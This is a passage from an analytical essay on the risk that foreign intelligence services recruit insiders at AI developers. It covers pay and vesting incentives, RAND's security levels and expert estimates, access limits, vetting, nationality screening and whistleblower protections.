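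Code is easier to copy than model weights because it sits on many employees' machines, but copying it leaves traces. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google left traces that nobody looked at for months.

### Pay, shares and job changes

High pay should make cash offers less effective. Hanna, the invented coatings engineer, valued her career and liberty at $1 million, so a 3% chance of capture had an expected cost of $30,000. Suppose an AI researcher also has $9 million in shares that she will receive only if she stays. The same chance of capture has an expected cost of $300,000, even if she has no scruples. A recruiter who pays $500 a report cannot match that, but a major intelligence service could. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for an ordinary operation by one of the leading services.

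High pay has a limited effect because many people spy for reasons other than money. Money was a motive for only 28% of the Americans in PERSEREC's latest group. Ding already worked for one of the world's richest companies when he accepted a start-up's offer to make him its chief technology officer. High pay for researchers also doesn't protect a developer from a bribed contractor, as the alleged payments to Coinbase's support staff suggest.

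Unvested shares make it harder to hire employees away openly, because employees lose the shares if they resign. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan told a Saudi royal he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. But the shares may also keep a resentful employee in a job he would otherwise have left, which makes him a better prospect for an intelligence officer than if he had resigned.

Frequent job changes probably help recruiters at the beginning. A researcher who hears from headhunters every week has little reason to suspect one more, and so is probably more likely to reply and less likely to report the message. People who have left can also talk about their old work without their former employer monitoring them. Kevin Mallory's Chinese contacts found him after his CIA clearance had lapsed. But a recruit who changes jobs loses access, which is one of the reasons Joseph Wippl gave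 for most agents dropping out.

Fast hiring also makes it easier to place an insider. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. These cases show that remote hiring can fail badly, though a routine IT job is much easier to get than one that involves a developer's best training methods.

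### Openness, family and belief

AI research has an open culture, and researchers often want to discuss technical problems with strangers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes them more receptive to elicitation, in which someone steers an apparently innocent conversation towards a secret. Conferences give recruiters an excuse to approach them, much as a lecture in Nanjing did for Xu Yanjun. An AI researcher may also have to guess which of her results the company regards as secret, whereas an engineer at a defence contractor is more likely to know which facts are classified. The argument is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement, and no published experiment has compared AI researchers with other engineers in this respect.

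Some employees have family in states that can put pressure on them. RAND points out that an adversary can threaten a target's relatives and friends, and that China has reportedly intimidated exiles around the world. The East German records partly support this concern, since the Stasi rarely threatened West German recruits but often threatened people whose lives it controlled. An engineer in California whose parents live in such a state falls between these groups, because the state controls her parents' lives but not hers. A threat should make her more likely to agree, but the Stasi's own survey suggests that people under pressure do worse work. The number of AI employees who have received such threats is unknown, and those with relatives abroad have not necessarily been threatened.

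A recruiter could also exploit an employee's strong beliefs about AI. RAND notes that an adversary can choose a false identity and a stated goal that suit the employee's views. Someone who thinks AI development should slow down, or that her company is too secretive, might help a person she believes is an ally, even if she would never knowingly help a foreign government. East Germany's foreign intelligence service attributed 4% of its West German sources to false-flag recruitment of this kind. Beliefs can also motivate an insider without any deception. Theodore Hall knowingly passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union because he feared an American monopoly of the weapon.

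But the same beliefs can make people refuse recruitment. An engineer who fears dangerous AI has a strong reason not to give a second government the means to build it. A person who thinks the public should know more can go to a journalist rather than an adversary. No known case at an AI developer shows which effect is larger.

| Feature of AI developers | Likely effect on yield | Strength of the reason |
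|---|---|---|
| Insights that fit in a conversation | Higher, if one disclosure counts as success | Strong |
| Weights on guarded servers | Lower for an insider acting alone | Strong, if the developer enforces the limits |
| High pay and unvested shares | Lower for cash offers to senior staff | Moderate, and weak for contractors |
| Frequent job changes and fast hiring | More replies and placed insiders, but shorter careers as sources | Moderate |
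| Open research culture | Higher for casual questioning | Moderate |
| Family within a state's reach | Higher for people the state actually threatens | Moderate for them, weak for staff as a whole |
| Strong beliefs about AI | Could go either way | Weak |

### What security experts expect

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, two of them specialists in insider threats. It then estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed with each of 38 methods. The following table reproduces RAND's estimates for three of the human methods.

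| Method | Major criminal group | Ordinary operation by a leading service | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a job candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

RAND counted an operation as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so these percentages are not the chances of stealing a model. It also assumed a target with only the basic security of an average technology company. The percentages are rough averages of opinions, which differed widely on human intelligence.

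RAND's estimate for bribery could hold even if 95% of the people approached refused. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing, and all decide independently, an operation has a 60% chance of recruiting at least one person if it approaches 18, and an 80% chance if it approaches 31. But each additional person approached could also report the operation, and RAND did not publish how many approaches the experts had in mind.

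The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for a workshop in May 2025 also ranked human intelligence as the greatest threat to algorithmic insights. The similar conclusions are reassuring, but the two groups are not fully independent because RAND ran both studies using the same framework. Neither study measured how often real approaches succeeded.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted them to insiders. The table combines the two sets and gives examples of measures that apply to staff.

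| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of staff measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new staff, an insider-threat programme, separate compartments for sensitive projects |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Reporting of relationships, travel rules, compulsory holidays |
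| 5 | Top-priority operations by those services | Clearances, no remote work on the most sensitive insights, on-site living quarters |

Insiders first appear among the threats considered at level 3, so a company at level 2 has not designed its defences to stop one of its own engineers. Even level 3 may not stop an engineer who receives money, equipment and advice from a foreign service, because the service's other methods belong to levels 4 and 5. Level 4 includes compulsory holidays, which give colleagues a chance to notice something that an employee has been hiding.

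Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI developers could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. Level 5 would take at least five years and require government help. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has openly acknowledged that ASL-3, one of its own security standards, does not cover sophisticated insiders. In a February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic explained that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues include employees who work with foreign intelligence services in this group. The admission is evidence that such a recruit could do serious damage, but not of how many employees would agree to become one.

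### Fewer people with access

The most direct response is to give fewer people access to the secrets. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests a compromise in which many employees can use the weights, but only through restricted software that makes copying them hard.

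An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a service approaches everyone with access, and each person independently has a 1% chance of agreeing. With 1,000 people, the service is almost certain to find at least one recruit. With 50, its chance falls to 39%. If two of the 50 must approve any copying of the weights, the service needs at least two recruits, and its chance falls to 9%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the service could spend more time on each of the 50 and one recruit might bring in a friend, as John Walker did.

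This works less well for insights. Researchers need to combine ideas from different projects, so keeping projects separate may slow a company's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless regard dividing work into compartments as the main defence, since a recruit in one compartment could reveal only part of what the company knows. At level 5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments could work in another. The experts mostly agreed that this would improve security and have serious drawbacks, but not on whether the benefits justified the drawbacks.

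### Checks, clearances and briefings

Government clearance investigations go much further than commercial checks. They cover finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental-health treatment, and may include a polygraph. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting parts of this system for AI staff with access to sensitive material, with new checks periodically or when someone's access changes significantly. More than 20 experts helped set the study's priorities, and vetting ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

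That modest ranking seems about right. Ames, Montes and Hanssen all held clearances while they spied. An investigation can find debts or an undisclosed relationship with a foreign official, but it cannot show how someone will react to an offer three years later. Spies are also so rare that most people flagged by any broad screening will be innocent. Vetting is probably more useful against placed insiders, whose identity or career history may be false from the start.

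Relationship reporting covers the period after hiring. Employees tell the security team about close foreign contacts or unusual offers, and the team can compare accounts from different employees. The comparison can reveal a suspicious pattern, such as ten invitations in a month from the same consultancy to write a paid report, even when each invitation looks harmless on its own. The scheme depends on employees believing that they can report a mistake without losing their jobs.

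Governments can help by telling developers which cover companies and tactics foreign intelligence services are using. Much of this information is classified, so a company may need cleared staff to receive it. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the AI Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, also provide unclassified warnings. Training and briefings would be cheap, but the published evidence on security awareness doesn't show how many approaches they would stop.

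### What developers and governments have adopted

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all warned staff about spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already use the measures at the first two levels. There is much less public evidence that developers use those at levels 3 and 4, partly because companies have good reason to keep details of their defences private.

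In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still described industry-wide clearance-style vetting as a proposal. Some AI employees need clearances to work on classified government projects, but that doesn't mean companies vet everyone with access to their most valuable methods this way. The same paper lists several ideas for formal partnerships between developers and the US government, some with partial precedents in existing programmes.

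California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifically requires protection against insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

Delaney and colleagues propose a template for developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each kind of access, how they vet staff, how many people their insider-risk programmes have flagged, and whether employees can privately report being targeted. This information would be useful, but the template does not cover how many approaches employees reported or what happened next, so regulators could not use it to calculate how often approaches succeed.

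### Screening by nationality

The most contested proposal is to restrict or exclude staff because of their nationality or family ties. Its supporters can point out that Chinese intelligence services have often sought out people of Chinese heritage, and that a state can threaten relatives within its borders. They can argue that these employees may face more pressure without claiming that they are less loyal.

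The case for excluding employees with close ties to a rival state is still weak. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 900 of them with such ties, and the rival state's intelligence service has recruited six of the 900 and four of the other 2,100. Employees with ties are then about 3.5 times as likely to be recruits. If the developer dismisses all 900, it removes six recruits and 894 people who did nothing wrong, and four recruits remain. The service can also target the remaining employees next.

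Excluding people also means losing talent, some of which may go to the rival. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen lost his American clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. More recently, some scientists of Chinese origin left the United States during the China Initiative, and the high rate of failed prosecutions gives their colleagues reason to doubt that security checks would be fair to them. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and make a company less attractive to good researchers.

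In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs with certain national-security requirements. A broader clearance system could bring more jobs under that exception, so the proposal for more vetting is hard to separate from the dispute about nationality.

A better response to the security concern is to assess people individually and limit everyone's access. An investigator can ask whether a particular person has relatives whom a state has threatened, and two-person approval works regardless of an insider's nationality. Immigrants will still bear some of the burden, because questions about foreign contacts take up more of their time than their native-born colleagues' time, and an investigator may treat ordinary family visits as suspicious.

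Exclusion could make threats more effective. Suppose police question an engineer's brother in her home country, and an officer then asks her for a favour. She can report it at once if she expects her employer to protect her job. But if she expects to lose her access because of her brother, she has a reason to hide the contact, which the officer can then also use against her.

### Whistleblowers and outside critics

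Security measures can also discourage employees from exposing wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include closer surveillance of staff, reviews of publications and social media rules at level 4. Records that help a company catch a spy could also help it identify an engineer who has collected evidence that a model is dangerous. The company could also describe an embarrassing disclosure as a security breach.

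Their answer is to protect whistleblowers from level 2 onwards, before the stricter measures begin. This order is sensible because an employee can usually report a danger without revealing how to train a model. California's law also protects certain employees who report serious risks. But legal protection will not help much if employees think the company reads every message they send, so they also need a reporting channel outside their managers' control.

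Such channels may also make false-flag approaches less effective. A recruiter posing as a representative of a safety group can offer a worried engineer a way to act on her concerns. If she already has a trusted way to reach a regulator, she has less reason to give files to a stranger. Protecting dissent may therefore also help prevent espionage, though nobody has tested this.

### Whether spies are worth the trouble

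An adversary may do better by hacking an AI developer or openly hiring its researchers than by recruiting an insider. RAND estimates that an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service has an over 80% chance of getting closer to a model's weights through previously unknown software flaws, compared with 60–80% through bribery. A state that has already developed its hacking tools can reuse them cheaply, and its officers need not risk arrest. A company can also lawfully benefit from a researcher's experience by offering her a senior post, as China's talent programmes have long done.

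This is a strong argument against assuming that every rival depends on spies. It is a weaker argument that intelligence services will not try to recruit them, because an insider can provide things that hacking and hiring cannot. A hacker can copy a file but cannot ask its author why earlier versions failed. A researcher hired away from the developer can explain the failures, but her knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves. An insider who stays in place can keep answering new questions and may also help the hackers get in.

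Better computer security could also make insiders more valuable to adversaries, as CPNI argued about organisations in general. If a developer moved its weights to an isolated network, outside hackers could no longer reach them without help, and an intelligence service would have more reason to recruit someone with physical access.
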